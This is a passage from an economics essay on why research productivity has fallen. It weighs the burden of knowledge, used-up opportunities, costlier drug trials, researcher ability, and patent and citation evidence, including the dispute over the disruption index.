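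His patent data are better evidence. Many of the inventors whose ages he found were working independently when they obtained a patent, and nobody needs a professorship or a grant to apply for one. Their age at first patent rose at about the same rate as the laureates' age. Waiting for academic posts and grants can't easily explain that, though the baby boom might explain some of it, and many of these inventors had presumably been to university.

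Scientists could be starting their careers later because there is more to learn or because permanent jobs take longer to get, and the timing of the doctorate is consistent with both. The age at highest degree rose by about four years, only half of the eight-year delay in starting an active career. Many scientists now spend the years after their doctorate in temporary research posts, partly learning things that a doctorate used to cover and partly waiting for a permanent job. Existing estimates don't separate the two. The difference matters for policy because a government could shorten the wait by changing how it funds science, but it can do much less about how much there is to learn.

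### Gains from working in teams

Larger teams do not necessarily mean that research is getting harder. Wuchty and colleagues found that team papers attract more citations than single-author papers, and that this advantage has grown, even excluding self-citations. Researchers may collaborate because it improves their work, in which case cheaper communication would have made science more productive as well as more collaborative.

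The growth of teams does no harm in Benjamin Jones's model either, because finding and managing teammates requires no resources. Research slows down because each person has fewer ideas, so the model depends on the assumption that broad researchers have more ideas than narrow ones. In *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili describe a long controversy over whether this is true, between those who think generalists benefit from access to a wider range of knowledge and those who emphasize the advantages of specializing.

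Specialization is also a poor guide to how much a person knows. Alnor (2026), in *Specialisation and experience of research teams*, gives the example of a postdoctoral researcher who is more specialized in heart transplantation than a professor with more experience of it. Four narrow specialists may also know more between them than two generalists, but Alnor says that most research on specialization has looked at individuals and ignored how teams pool their expertise.

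The time between an inventor's successive patents showed no trend, while the number of inventors per patent rose by 35%. If each patent's credit is divided equally among its inventors, output per active inventor fell by about a quarter between 1975 and 1999. Larger teams would have made up for this decline only if their patents were worth a third more.

### How much of the decline the burden could explain

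Benjamin Jones used a model to connect the behaviour of inventors to economic growth, but did not test the connection with data on growth. In *Age and Great Invention*, however, he roughly estimates the output lost because careers have started later. Other things being equal, a person who starts at 31 instead of 23 produces about 30% less over a lifetime.

He compares this with the fall in output per researcher. The number of Americans producing knowledge for a living rose about 19-fold during the twentieth century, while productivity rose about sixfold. At a steady growth rate, the yearly gain in productivity also rose sixfold, so each researcher contributed about 32% as much to it in 2000 as in 1900 (6 ÷ 19). He writes that the 30% loss from later starts could explain nearly half of this 68% drop.

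"Nearly half" is a high estimate of the share of the fall explained by later starts. Measured by proportional changes, they explain about a third. If later starts reduced output to 70% of its earlier level, other causes must have reduced the remaining output by about 55% to bring it down to 32%.

His comparison also uses the absolute productivity gain per researcher. Bloom and colleagues use growth rates, and by that measure research productivity fell 19-fold over the century, because growth was steady while the number of researchers rose 19-fold. A 30% loss accounts for a 1.4-fold fall, which leaves a fall of more than 13-fold to explain.

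Even this may be an overestimate, because the official figures measure output per working researcher, not per lifetime. Someone still studying at 28 produces no discoveries but may not be counted as a researcher either. If students aren't counted, delayed careers lower the measured figure only by removing some of the most productive years from the average. His estimates for scientists and engineers then imply that average output per working year falls by only about 12%, assuming retirement at 65. Many doctoral students are paid from research budgets, so the true figure is probably between 12% and 30%.

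Specialization could add to this, but nobody has estimated by how much. If expertise narrowed by 6% a decade throughout the century, as the patents suggest it did towards the end, and ideas per person fell in proportion, research productivity would fall by a further 1.9-fold. This and the full 30% loss from later starts would together explain a 2.7-fold fall, leaving a roughly sevenfold fall that the burden of knowledge doesn't explain. Both assumptions are guesses, and the second could greatly understate the loss if a broad education matters more than proportionally for having good ideas.

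So the burden is probably real, but on present evidence it is too small to be the main reason research productivity has fallen. If researchers were having fewer ideas because they knew too little of their fields, each unit of research should also yield fewer patents, but Fort and colleagues recently found that among American firms it has yielded more.

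## Other explanations: used-up opportunities, costlier experiments and a changing workforce

The burden of knowledge leaves most of the fall in research productivity unexplained. Researchers may also have already made the easiest discoveries, or experiments may cost more than before. The average researcher may be less able, or firms and scientists may be pursuing something other than growth. These explanations have different implications for the future, because a field can't regain its easy discoveries, while a government or company can change how it runs trials or rewards scientists.

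### Used-up opportunities

In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Kortum (1997) built a model to explain why American research employment had risen sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant. In the model, researchers try out techniques at random, and only a technique better than all earlier ones counts as a breakthrough, which raises productivity and earns a patent.

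Suppose a chemist tests dyes one at a time, and the brightness of each is a random draw from the same distribution. After n tests, each of the n dyes is equally likely to be the brightest, so the latest one has a 1/n chance of being a record. The tenth dye has a 10% chance and the thousandth has a 0.1% chance. The chemist can expect about three records in the first 10 tests, five in the first 100 and seven or eight in the first 1,000.

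Each tenfold increase in the total number of tests therefore adds only two or three records. To keep setting records at a steady rate, the chemist's employer has to increase the number of tests exponentially. Firms may be willing to pay for this because a given percentage improvement is worth more in a larger market.

The 1/n rule holds for any continuous distribution, but the size of each improvement depends on the upper tail, which describes how rare the very best techniques are. The table shows the median best result for three distributions, each scaled to equal 100 after ten tests.

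| Tests so far | Quality has a ceiling | Thin tail (exponential) | Fat tail (Pareto) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 106 | 184 | 213 |
| 1,000 | 107 | 269 | 459 |
| 10,000 | 107 | 354 | 989 |

In the first case, quality is spread evenly up to a ceiling, so progress soon stops. With the thin tail, each tenfold increase in tests adds about 85 points, so exponentially growing research produces linear growth, as in Philippon's additive model. With the fat tail, each tenfold increase roughly doubles the best result, so exponentially growing research produces exponential growth. Kortum could reproduce the American record only by restricting the distributions that researchers draw from.

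With the fat-tailed distribution in the table, the share of techniques that reach the required quality falls to an eighth each time that quality doubles. Research productivity therefore also falls to an eighth each time technology doubles. This corresponds to a β of 3, close to the estimates for the American economy.

In this example the distribution never changes, so each discovery raises the level that the next one must beat, and success becomes less likely. If each discovery instead improved the whole distribution in proportion, the chance of success would never fall, and growth would follow Romer's equation. *A search theoretic model of productivity, science and innovation*, which examines 32 American manufacturing industries, argues that science has an effect of this kind, because firms that draw on it search among more novel ideas and are more likely to find an improvement.

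If opportunities are running out, researchers' attempts should succeed less often, regardless of their ability or the cost of their experiments. A fall in patents per researcher originally inspired models like Kortum's. But Fort and colleagues found that patents per unit of research have risen, which counts against this explanation unless firms now patent smaller improvements.

### More combinations than anyone can test

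People make new ideas by combining old ones, so the pool of techniques may not be fixed. Martin Weitzman worked out the consequences in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). A stock of 100 ideas forms 4,950 pairs and a stock of 200 forms 19,900, so doubling the number of ideas roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Possible combinations multiply faster than people can use them. Weitzman argued that growth is limited by people's ability to "process an abundance of potentially new ideas into usable form" (quoted in James, Kotak and Tsomocos, *Ideas, Idea Processing, and TFP Growth in the US*, 2022).

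Charles Jones took this further in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023), where a recipe can include any number of ingredients, so each new ingredient doubles the number of possible recipes. If the distribution of recipe quality has a thin tail, each doubling adds a fixed amount to the quality of the best recipe, which therefore rises in proportion to the number of ingredients. Technology then grows exponentially if the number of ingredients does, without the fat tail that Kortum's model needs.

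That result explains how growth can last, but it doesn't restore constant research productivity. In Jones's model, the number of researchers must still keep growing for the number of ingredients to grow exponentially. He also assumes that researchers find the best of all the recipes their ingredients allow. Forty ingredients make about 1.1 trillion recipes, and a million researchers who each tested a thousand a year would need 1,100 years to try them all. With fifty ingredients they would need more than a million years. Unless researchers can tell in advance which recipes are promising, they can only test a tiny fraction at random. The best recipe they find then depends on how many they test rather than how many are possible, so the 1/n rule applies again.

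James and colleagues asked whether the supply of ideas or the capacity to develop them has limited American growth. They inferred how many firms pursue long-term innovation from the volatility of individual share prices, because in their model volatility is lower when more firms do so. By this measure, innovation was low from 1850 to 1941, high from 1946 to 1969, and low again after 1980, much like TFP growth. The measure didn't rise during the great inventions of the late nineteenth century, so they concluded that a shortage of ideas wasn't limiting growth then. They concluded the same about the years since 1980 because the measure and TFP growth had both returned to a low level.

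The inference about recent decades is weak. It depends on a model in which two periods with the same low readings must have the same cause, but a shortage of good ideas could have replaced a shortage of patient investors without changing the readings much. Share prices are also volatile for many reasons.

### Costlier experiments: the case of new drugs

Even if good ideas are as common as ever, research productivity falls when testing each one costs more. Drug development is the best-known case. Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues found in *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* (2012) that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950, a total fall of about 80-fold. They called the pattern "Eroom's law", spelling the "Moore" in Moore's law backwards.

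It happened while many laboratory methods were becoming far cheaper. By their account, each chemist could make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year after the 1980s and 1990s, and DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster. Scannell and colleagues proposed four main causes for the decline:

- A new drug has to improve on existing ones, many of which are effective and cheap because their patents have expired.
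- Regulators tighten their requirements after each safety scandal and seldom relax them. After thalidomide caused birth defects, for example, a 1962 American law required companies to prove that a drug works as well as that it is safe.
- Companies that had profited from research in the past kept adding staff and money without checking what the additions achieved.
- Companies put too much faith in testing huge numbers of molecules against a single protein, and relied less on older methods, such as animal tests, that may have predicted the effect on patients better.

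The need to beat existing drugs resembles Kortum's model, but Scannell and colleagues distinguish it from running out of good compounds. An excellent ulcer drug may still be undiscovered, but it would be worth little if patients can already buy a cheap one that works almost as well.

Their last cause helps explain how cheap screening could fail to produce more drugs. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, calculated that raising the correlation between a test's results and a drug's value in patients by 0.1 (from 0.4 to 0.5, for example) can matter as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many molecules. A company that screens more molecules with a worse test can therefore easily end up with worse candidates.

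Costlier testing would raise spending on each drug candidate, while a growing scarcity of good compounds would make more candidates fail. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016) found signs of both in confidential company data. They estimated that each approved drug cost about 2.5 times as much, after inflation, as in their 2003 study, including failures and the cost of capital. The share of drugs entering human trials that won approval had fallen from 21.5% to 11.8%. That alone would raise the cost of each approval 1.8-fold, and higher spending per candidate accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.35. More failures don't prove that good compounds are scarcer, because a higher standard of proof or worse methods of choosing candidates would have the same effect.

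Ringel, Scannell and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking Eroom's Law*, found that the number of new drugs per billion dollars stopped falling around 2010 and then rose. They credited better evidence about which proteins to target, much of it from human genetics, and a shift towards diseases with few good treatments, such as rare genetic disorders. The recovery is hard to explain if companies were simply using up a fixed stock of compounds. But drugs for rare diseases help fewer patients, so the number of drugs per dollar may have recovered more than the health gained per dollar.

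### Equipment as a separate input

Most research requires equipment and materials as well as people, and clinical trials are an extreme case. Bloom and colleagues include all three in research effort, and they show that research productivity would still be constant if Romer were right and researchers' output depended on equipment. But their method adds people and equipment together as if a laboratory could always exchange one for the other.

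Researchers and equipment may instead be complements, meaning each is of little use without the other. Suppose a laboratory's output is 2 × L × K ÷ (L + K), where L is the number of researchers and K the number of instruments. With 100 of each, its output is 100.

| Researchers | Instruments | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 200 | 100 | 133 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 182 |

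The laboratory's output with 100 researchers stays below 200 however many instruments it buys. An economist who looked only at its total spending would see research productivity collapse, even though doubling both inputs would still double output and the laboratory has not used up any opportunities.

Fort and colleagues cite two papers, by Growiec and colleagues (2022) and Ekerdt (2024), in which researchers and research capital are complements and a decline in capital makes ideas harder to find. But Ekerdt's estimates suggest that equipment and other non-labour inputs have grown much faster than the research workforce over the long run. Ekerdt attributes at least 77% of the growth in ideas since the early 1960s to these inputs. If equipment and researchers are complements, equipment that outgrows the workforce adds less and less, and the growth of ideas slows.

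When research is held back by complementarity, as in a laboratory that lacks people or instruments, adding more of the scarce input should raise output sharply. The same addition should not have that effect in an exhausted field, where little is left to discover.

### Less able researchers

The number of American researchers has risen about sixfold since 1960. If the most able people were already doing research, the newcomers are probably less able on average. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. Ekerdt and Wu (2026) update the estimate to a 52.6% fall by 2021.

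They could not observe ability directly, so they inferred it from pay. In a survey that followed college graduates between 2010 and 2015, people who left research had been earning about 8% less than those who stayed. People who entered research from other jobs had been earning about 20% more than the graduates who stayed in such jobs. If the people who switch are those closest to the borderline between research and other work, this suggests that borderline researchers are less able than the average researcher.

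However, most of the estimated decline comes from the growth of college education rather than from graduates crowding into research. The share of workers with degrees rose from about 10% in 1960 to 37% in 2017, while the share of those graduates who did research fell from 5.6% to 3.7%. Researchers were thus chosen slightly more selectively from a much less select group of graduates. Ekerdt and Wu estimate how much less select graduates became from the growing spread of their pay, since people of more varied ability should have more varied earnings.

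Ekerdt and Wu support the estimate with other evidence. Two long-running surveys of Americans, begun in 1979 and 1997, include scores on a military aptitude test. Those who became scientists and engineers had lower and more varied scores in the later survey, while other workers' scores showed no such change. Inventors who obtained their first patents in the 2010s also received about 42% fewer citations early in their careers than those who started in the 1980s, after adjustments for year, technology and number of co-inventors. They acknowledge that the burden of knowledge might explain some of the difference in citations.

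The size of the decline is less certain than its direction. The estimate assumes that selection caused the entire increase in the spread of graduates' pay, although new technology and changes in how firms set pay could also have widened the spread. If other causes produced a tenth of the increase, the estimated fall in ability would shrink by about 15%, according to the sensitivity figures in the 2026 appendix. The model also assumes a fixed pool of talent, so it leaves out any gain from employing able women whom laboratories used to turn away.

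### Whether dividing by wages corrects for ability

Bloom and colleagues argue that dividing research spending by wages already corrects for falling talent. Whether it does depends on whose wage they use.

Suppose a country employs 100 researchers at $50,000 each and then hires 100 more who are half as able and earn $25,000. Spending rises from $5 million to $7.5 million. Dividing that by $50,000, the pay for the original level of ability, correctly gives the equivalent of 150 original researchers. Dividing by the new average pay of $37,500 gives 200, which is just the headcount and no longer corrects for the new researchers' lower ability.

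If the expansion of colleges lowered the average ability of both graduates and researchers, as Ekerdt and Wu estimate, the graduate wage that Bloom and colleagues use has the same problem as the $37,500 average. It would work if researchers' average ability had fallen and graduates' had stayed the same.

Ekerdt and Wu are right about the method, but their correction explains only a small part of the long decline. A halving of researchers' ability over 57 years is a fall of about 1.2% a year. Bloom and colleagues tested a wage adjustment almost that large and still found that research productivity had fallen about 20-fold since the 1930s.

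The correction makes more difference to forecasts. Expansion lowers average ability only while the share of workers in research is rising. If the population doubles and the share stays constant, researchers are as able as before, but duplicated work (a λ below one) would still get worse as their number grew. Ekerdt and Wu therefore subtract the fall in ability before they estimate β, which lowers their estimate from about 1.7 to 0.9. Their starting figure is below the 3.1 of Bloom and colleagues because their count of researchers grows more slowly. With population growth of 1% a year, their forecast for long-run income growth rises from 0.58% to 1.08% a year.

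That forecast seems somewhat too high. It is based on 2.6% annual growth in the number of researchers, which would multiply that number by about 4.4 over 57 years, but they report a sixfold increase. With that increase, the correction lowers β from about 2.1 to 1.3 and raises long-run growth by a factor of 1.6 instead of 1.85.

### Defensive research, public funding and scientific careers

Research can also yield less growth if companies that dominate their markets do it mainly to keep competitors out. *Patents to Products* (Argente, Baslandze and colleagues, 2020) matched the text of patents to the consumer goods that firms later sold. Market leaders relied more on patents than smaller firms did, but introduced new products at a lower rate. After leaders patented, their sales rose by more than their new products could explain, and competitors launched fewer products.

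Inventors may also achieve less at such firms. Akcigit and Goldschlag (2023), in *Where Have All the "Creative Talents" Gone?*, found that when an established firm hired an inventor, the inventor's pay rose by 12.6% and innovative output fell by 6% to 11%, compared with inventors hired by young firms. Even if every American inventor had moved from a young firm to an established one, an 11% drop in output would explain only a 1.1-fold fall in research productivity.

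The decline of public research could matter more, because government laboratories and universities produce knowledge that many firms can use. Federal spending on research and development fell from almost 2% of American GDP in the mid-1960s to well under 1% in recent years, while business spending grew. *Public R&D Spillovers and Productivity Growth* (Dyèvre, 2024) estimates that the decline in public research could explain about a third of the slowdown in American productivity growth since the 1950s. But research productivity fell mostly because research effort rose, not because growth slowed. Weaker public research could explain the part of the fall that comes from rising effort only if it also kept the extra private research from raising growth.

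Competition for university jobs and grants may reward safe projects over ambitious ones. Bhattacharya and Packalen (2020), in *Stagnation and Scientific Incentives*, argue that scientists have moved towards incremental work with quick and fairly certain results, and that this has caused science to stagnate. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared American biologists on ordinary government grants with similarly accomplished ones funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a charity that tolerates early failure and supports people for longer. The Hughes scientists published highly cited papers at a much higher rate. The institute chooses its scientists carefully, so some of the gap may reflect differences in talent that the comparison didn't account for. If the rest is due to the funding, there were still ambitious discoveries to be made by scientists who had the freedom to look for them.

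### Fields that stop expanding

Most of these explanations predict that research productivity falls while a field grows, so they are hard to tell apart using evidence from a growing field. Their predictions differ more for a field whose research effort and share of the workforce stay constant.

| Explanation | Research productivity once the field stops expanding |
|---|---|
| Used-up opportunities | Keeps falling, but more and more slowly |
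| Costlier experiments | Falls only while the cost of each experiment keeps rising |
| Equipment and people out of balance | Recovers if the field acquires more of the scarce input |
| Less able researchers | Levels off once the older, more select generation has retired |
| Defensive or cautious research | Stays low until incentives change |

In Kortum's model, if all past research in a field amounts to 25 years' work at the present level, breakthroughs will come half as often after another 25 years of constant effort. If research productivity were falling only because new recruits were less able, it would stop falling within a generation, and it might rise if the field shrank and kept its best people. Longer training and narrower expertise would keep reducing productivity as long as knowledge accumulated.

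Among the crops that Bloom and colleagues studied, cotton and wheat came closest to this test, because total research effort at most doubled in forty years. Research productivity rose for cotton but fell almost fourfold for wheat. The rise for cotton is hard to reconcile with steadily disappearing opportunities, unless genetic modification created new ones. An influx of less able scientists can't fully explain the fall for wheat, because doubling the number of researchers would only have halved average productivity even if the newcomers had contributed nothing.

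## Counting ideas directly: patents and scientific papers

Almost all the evidence so far infers the flow of ideas from growth. Researchers can also count ideas directly, using patents and scientific papers. Fort and colleagues did this with patents. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Park, Leahey and Funk looked instead at how later work cites each paper and patent, and concluded that researchers break with the past less often than they used to.

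### Patents per research dollar

Fort and colleagues linked Census Bureau records of nearly all private American employers outside farming, from 1977 to 2021, to the patents those employers obtained. The patent office takes 2.6 years on average to grant an application, so they counted only patents that firms had applied for by 2016.

After inflation, firms' research spending nearly tripled over the period, while growth in sales per worker stayed about the same. Patents per dollar rose to about 1.5 times their starting level, though they should have fallen if ideas were getting harder to find. Fort and colleagues adjusted spending for consumer prices. Dividing by skilled wages instead, as Bloom and colleagues do, would have made the rise larger, because those wages have grown faster than prices.

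A national average can rise just because the mix of firms changes, so they also compared each firm with itself over time. They estimated the percentage increase in a firm's patents when its accumulated research spending rises by 1%. This elasticity rose from 0.26 in the late 1970s to 0.48 in the 2010s (the last figure is 0.51 in their appendix). A firm that doubled its accumulated research spending could expect 20% more patents at an elasticity of 0.26 and 39% more at 0.48. When they measured research by the payroll of laboratories or professional offices, or replaced patents with citations, the elasticities mostly rose or stayed flat.

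They then tested whether the average firm was patenting less for a given amount of research. Average patenting fell significantly throughout the period in two of the 18 versions of this test, both of which counted ordinary patent grants. It was flat, rising or mixed in 15 others.

These 18 results are hard to interpret because they depend on the unit of money. Fort and colleagues estimate an equation in which a firm's patents equal c × R^η, where R is its accumulated research and η is the elasticity. The test is whether c fell. Suppose a firm has $1 million of accumulated research. If R is measured in dollars, it is 1,000,000, and raising η from 0.26 to 0.48 multiplies R^η by 21, so c has to fall by a factor of 21 for the firm's patents to stay the same. If R is measured in millions of dollars, it is 1, and R^η is 1 whatever the elasticity, so c doesn't have to fall. A fall in c may therefore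 reflect only the rise in η, so the comparison of patents with dollars is easier to trust.

The link between patents and growth has not weakened since the late 1970s, but there is little sign that it is still getting stronger. Between 1977 and 1982, a firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster than another's had sales per worker that grew 1.2 points faster. Between 2012 and 2017, the difference was 3.7 points. Most of this increase came at the start, since the difference was already 4.7 points in 1982–87 and has ranged from 2.3 to 4.4 since then.

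Sales growth that patents don't predict did weaken. Over the eight five-year periods from 1977 to 2017, the sales growth of patenting firms added up to 70 percentage points. Fort and colleagues attribute 19 of these to the firms' own patents, 26 to changes in employment and 25 to all other factors. In the last decade of that span, patents added four points and those other factors subtracted four.

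### Breakthrough patents

Firms could also raise their patent counts by patenting smaller ideas. To check for this, Fort and colleagues used a measure that *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2021) introduced. A patent scores highly if its text differs from the patents of the previous five years and resembles those of the next five. The telephone patent scores highly because few earlier inventors had described anything like a telephone and many later ones did. Asterisk lists the elevator, the typewriter and frozen food as other high scorers. Fort and colleagues call a patent a breakthrough if its score is in the top 5% of all American patents since 1836.

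The number of breakthroughs surged in the middle of the period, when firms were developing the personal computer and the internet. It then plummeted, but had begun to recover by 2011, when this part of the data ends. Breakthroughs per research dollar rose and fell similarly but ended above their late-1970s level. Manufacturers' share of breakthroughs fell from 73% in the 1970s to 12% in the 2010s, while the share from software, telecommunications and other information businesses rose from 7% to 37%.

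We would expect a rise and fall like this if ideas are plentiful in a new field and become scarcer as it matures. It fits the theory of Aghion and colleagues, in which new products restart the process. But one burst in 35 years doesn't show that new fields arrive often enough to keep research productivity constant.

The measure also can't detect a general decline in originality, because Fort and colleagues remove differences between years before they rank the patents. If every patent in a given year were slightly less original, the number of breakthroughs would stay the same. Bowen and colleagues did find a general decline in another analysis of patent texts. According to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Bowen's team showed that the average patent's potential to disrupt earlier technology had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010.

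### Why listed companies look worse

Among publicly traded companies, patents per research dollar rose along with the national figure for about a decade, then fell and ended below where they started. These are the companies in Compustat, the database in which Bloom and colleagues found some of their steepest declines in research productivity.

Listed companies have become less typical of American inventors. Fort and colleagues could match 63% of patents to them in the late 1970s but only 55% by the 2010s, as patenting moved towards smaller firms and away from manufacturing. Listed companies' research spending rose more than fourfold, compared with less than threefold for all firms. Studying only listed companies therefore overstates the growth in research spending and misses a growing share of patents. Breakthroughs and citations per dollar still rose among listed companies, but by less.

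Bloom and colleagues measured growth rather than patents, so the difference in patents doesn't overturn their result. Across all firms in the Census records, research spending rose 2.9-fold while growth stayed roughly flat, so growth per research dollar fell about 3% a year. That is slower than the 4% to 14% a year that Bloom and colleagues found for listed companies, but still a large decline.

### Patents as a measure of ideas

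Many ideas are never patented, and firms keep some of them as trade secrets. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that unpatented ideas might matter more for growth and might be getting harder to find.

Patenting habits may have changed too. A firm that once filed one patent on an invention might now file three, to make the invention harder for rivals to copy. Fort and colleagues reply that if patents had become less meaningful, their link to growth should have weakened. But they measured the link between the percentage growth of a firm's patent stock and the growth of its sales. Once a firm has filed three patents per idea for some time, its stock and its yearly number of new patents are both three times as large, so the stock grows by the same percentage as before. Firms in general could therefore file more patents per idea without weakening the link.

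Citations are an imperfect check on a patent's quality because they also depend on how many later patents there are to cite it. American firms obtained about four times as many patents a year in the 2010s as in the late 1970s, so a patent of the same quality should collect more citations.

The estimates don't establish cause and effect either. A firm that comes across a promising technology will probably both spend more on research and obtain more patents. Fort and colleagues argue that such luck would need to have a stronger effect over time to explain a rising elasticity, and that this would itself suggest that ideas were not getting harder to find. This is a good answer if the luck is technological, but not if firms with large research budgets became keener to patent for other reasons, such as rivals building large portfolios.

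The Census survey of research spending may also introduce error. It concentrated on large manufacturers until 1992, when it began to include many more firms whose research was unknown. A firm's patents rise less than proportionally with its research, so smaller firms may get more patents per dollar, and adding them could have raised the national ratio a little. The comparisons of each firm with itself should largely avoid this problem.

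A more basic limit is that the records start in 1977, and patents per researcher had been falling before then. Most of the long decline that Bloom and colleagues measured also came before the 1980s, so even if Fort and colleagues are right, their evidence covers only the last and mildest part of it.

### How patents can multiply while growth stalls

Suppose that every patent is a real idea of constant quality. Patents per researcher could still rise while growth per researcher fell. If extra researchers don't duplicate each other's work, the yearly addition to technology in the idea production function is

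dA/dt = δ × S × A^(1−β)

where A is the level of technology, S is research effort and δ is a constant (the α of earlier equations). Dividing by S gives the amount that each researcher adds, which is proportional to A^(1−β). Dividing by A as well gives the growth that each researcher produces, which is proportional to A^(−β). If β is between 0 and 1, the first quantity rises as technology advances and the second falls. The table sets both to 1 at the start and assumes that β is 0.5.

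| Level of technology | Amount added per researcher | Growth per researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 400 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

The interpretation of a rise in patents per researcher therefore depends on how much each patent raises technology. If each patent raises it by a fixed percentage, patents per researcher measures research productivity, and a 1.5-fold rise directly contradicts Bloom and colleagues. If each patent raises it by a fixed amount, the rise shows only that β is below 1, and research productivity could still be falling.

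When Fort and colleagues estimate the link between patents and growth, they effectively treat each patent as adding a fixed amount to a firm's stock. Enlarging that stock by 10% takes one new patent at a firm with 10 patents and 100 at a firm with 1,000. If a 10% larger stock always goes with the same growth in sales, each new patent brings much less growth to the larger firm than to the smaller one.

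By their own figures, firms' patents predicted an average of 2.5 percentage points of sales growth per five-year period between 1977 and 1987, and 2 points between 2007 and 2017, although research spending nearly tripled. So even the growth they attribute to firms' own ideas has fallen relative to research. They acknowledge this and point out that a firm's patent stock grows fastest in percentage terms with its first patents and must then slow. Growth could still accelerate nationally if firms built on one another's ideas. They found that the national patent stock did grow faster over the period, with large swings. But for research productivity to stay constant by this measure, the stock's growth rate would have had to rise about as much as research spending did.

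A patent can't represent a fixed gain in TFP either. Firms now obtain about four times as many patents a year as in the late 1970s. If Philippon is right that American TFP has risen by about the same amount every year, each patent is now accompanied by about a quarter of the TFP gain it was then. Either the typical patent has become a smaller idea or the economy is making less use of it.

### When better firms stop gaining ground

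Economists who think the economy makes less use of ideas usually start with shifts in market share. A country's productivity is an average across its firms, weighted by size, so it rises when firms improve or when customers switch to more productive ones.

Suppose a country has two firms of equal size, one with a productivity of 100 and the other with 150, and both improve by 2% over a year. The country's productivity rises by 2% if their market shares stay equal, by 2.8% if the more productive firm's share grows to 52%, and by only 1.2% if that share shrinks to 48%, even though inventors have done equally well in all three cases.

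Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2017) tested this with Census records in *Declining Dynamism, Allocative Efficiency, and the Productivity Slowdown*. According to Asterisk's summary, the average firm's productivity has grown as fast as before, but less productive firms have gained market share from more productive ones.

In *What Happened to U.S. Business Dynamism?* (2020), Akcigit and Ates used a model to compare four possible causes of rising market concentration, fewer new firms, and related changes: corporate taxes, research subsidies, the cost of starting a firm, and the rate at which lagging firms catch up with their industry's leader. Slower catching up explained almost all of the change. They interpret it as slower diffusion of knowledge, but Asterisk objects that the model includes only the chance that a laggard catches up, which could fall for other reasons.

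EIG, the think tank where Fort's co-author Goldschlag works, adds other possible explanations. The labour force has grown more slowly since the 1970s, which reduces the number of new firms. Market leaders are more likely to have political connections and less likely to innovate. Federal regulation seems a weaker explanation, since Goldschlag and Tabarrok found that it could not by itself account for the decline in business dynamism.

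Suppose new ideas added one point a year to growth in the late 1970s. If research productivity had stayed constant, a near-tripling of research would have raised that to almost three points, so weaker markets would need to have taken away nearly two points a year. That is a large effect but not an impossible one, and it is far more believable than the 44 points a year needed to explain the whole period since the 1930s.

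Whether the estimates of Fort and colleagues show a drag of that size depends on the starting date. Between 1982–87 and 2012–17, the part of annual growth in sales per worker that patents and firms' size and age don't explain fell by about two percentage points. Compared with 1977–82, it didn't fall at all. Those years included two recessions, so they are a poor baseline, but the result is not very firm if moving the baseline by five years removes it.

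This unexplained growth also may not measure how well markets work. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from other firms' ideas, perhaps because the largest companies have become better at keeping rivals out. The share of breakthroughs belonging to firms with at least 10,000 employees did rise again, from 57% in the 1990s to 67% in the 2010s. But other firms would also benefit less if ideas had become narrower. Even in a competitive market, an improvement to one company's checkout software helps its rivals less than the invention of the barcode did.

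The stock-market value of patents is ambiguous in the same way. Asterisk reports that a 2025 version of Fort and colleagues' paper found a fall in the market value of the average patent. Asterisk takes this as a sign that markets reward good technology less than before, but investors would also pay less for patents that contained smaller ideas.

### How the disruption index works

Park, Leahey and Funk tried to measure whether ideas have become narrower or more derivative. They applied a citation measure, the CD index, to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. The idea is that if a paper overturns earlier work, later authors will cite it and stop citing what came before. If it builds on earlier work, they will cite both. The index sorts later papers, usually those from the next five years, into three groups:

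- F papers cite the paper but none of its references.
- B papers cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- R papers cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself.

The index is then

CD = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

It runs from −1 to 1. For example, a paper with six F papers, two B papers and two R papers scores (6 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.4, which makes it fairly disruptive.

The average score fell steeply. In the 2021 preprint *The decline of disruptive science and technology*, the average for papers was already 0.10 lower in 1950 than in 1945, and 0.16 lower by 1959. According to INSEAD, the business school where Park works, the finding came up in congressional hearings and White House speeches. The researchers claimed only that breakthroughs made up a shrinking share of a growing literature, not that they had stopped.

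An important paper can have a low score. Much useful research improves an existing method, and those who cite the research usually cite the method too, which lowers the score. The average Nobel-winning paper scores only 0.13, compared with 0.04 for the average paper.

### Missing references

If the database lists no references for a paper, no later paper can be counted as citing them, so B and R are both zero. A single citation then gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argued in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that such entries had produced most of the decline.

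The original charts omitted about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with a score of exactly 1 because of a bug in the plotting software, although the averages included them. Holst and colleagues drew random samples of 100 papers and 100 patents with a score of 1 and no recorded references, and checked the original documents. Of these, 93 papers and 98 patents had references that the databases had failed to record.

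Such errors produce a falling trend if they are more common in old records. Suppose the typical paper scores 0.03 in every year, but 10% of papers from 1945 and 1% of papers from 2010 have no recorded references and therefore score 1. The average score would fall from 0.127 to 0.040 even though science hadn't changed. When Holst and colleagues removed the perfect scores, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

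*Nature* published their criticism in August 2026 under a more cautious title than before, which said that errors in the data "can partially drive" the decline. Vincent Ginis, who led the project at the Brussels university VUB, said in a university statement that almost the entire decline disappears after correction. He added that this doesn't show science is becoming more groundbreaking.

### The reply and what remains of the decline

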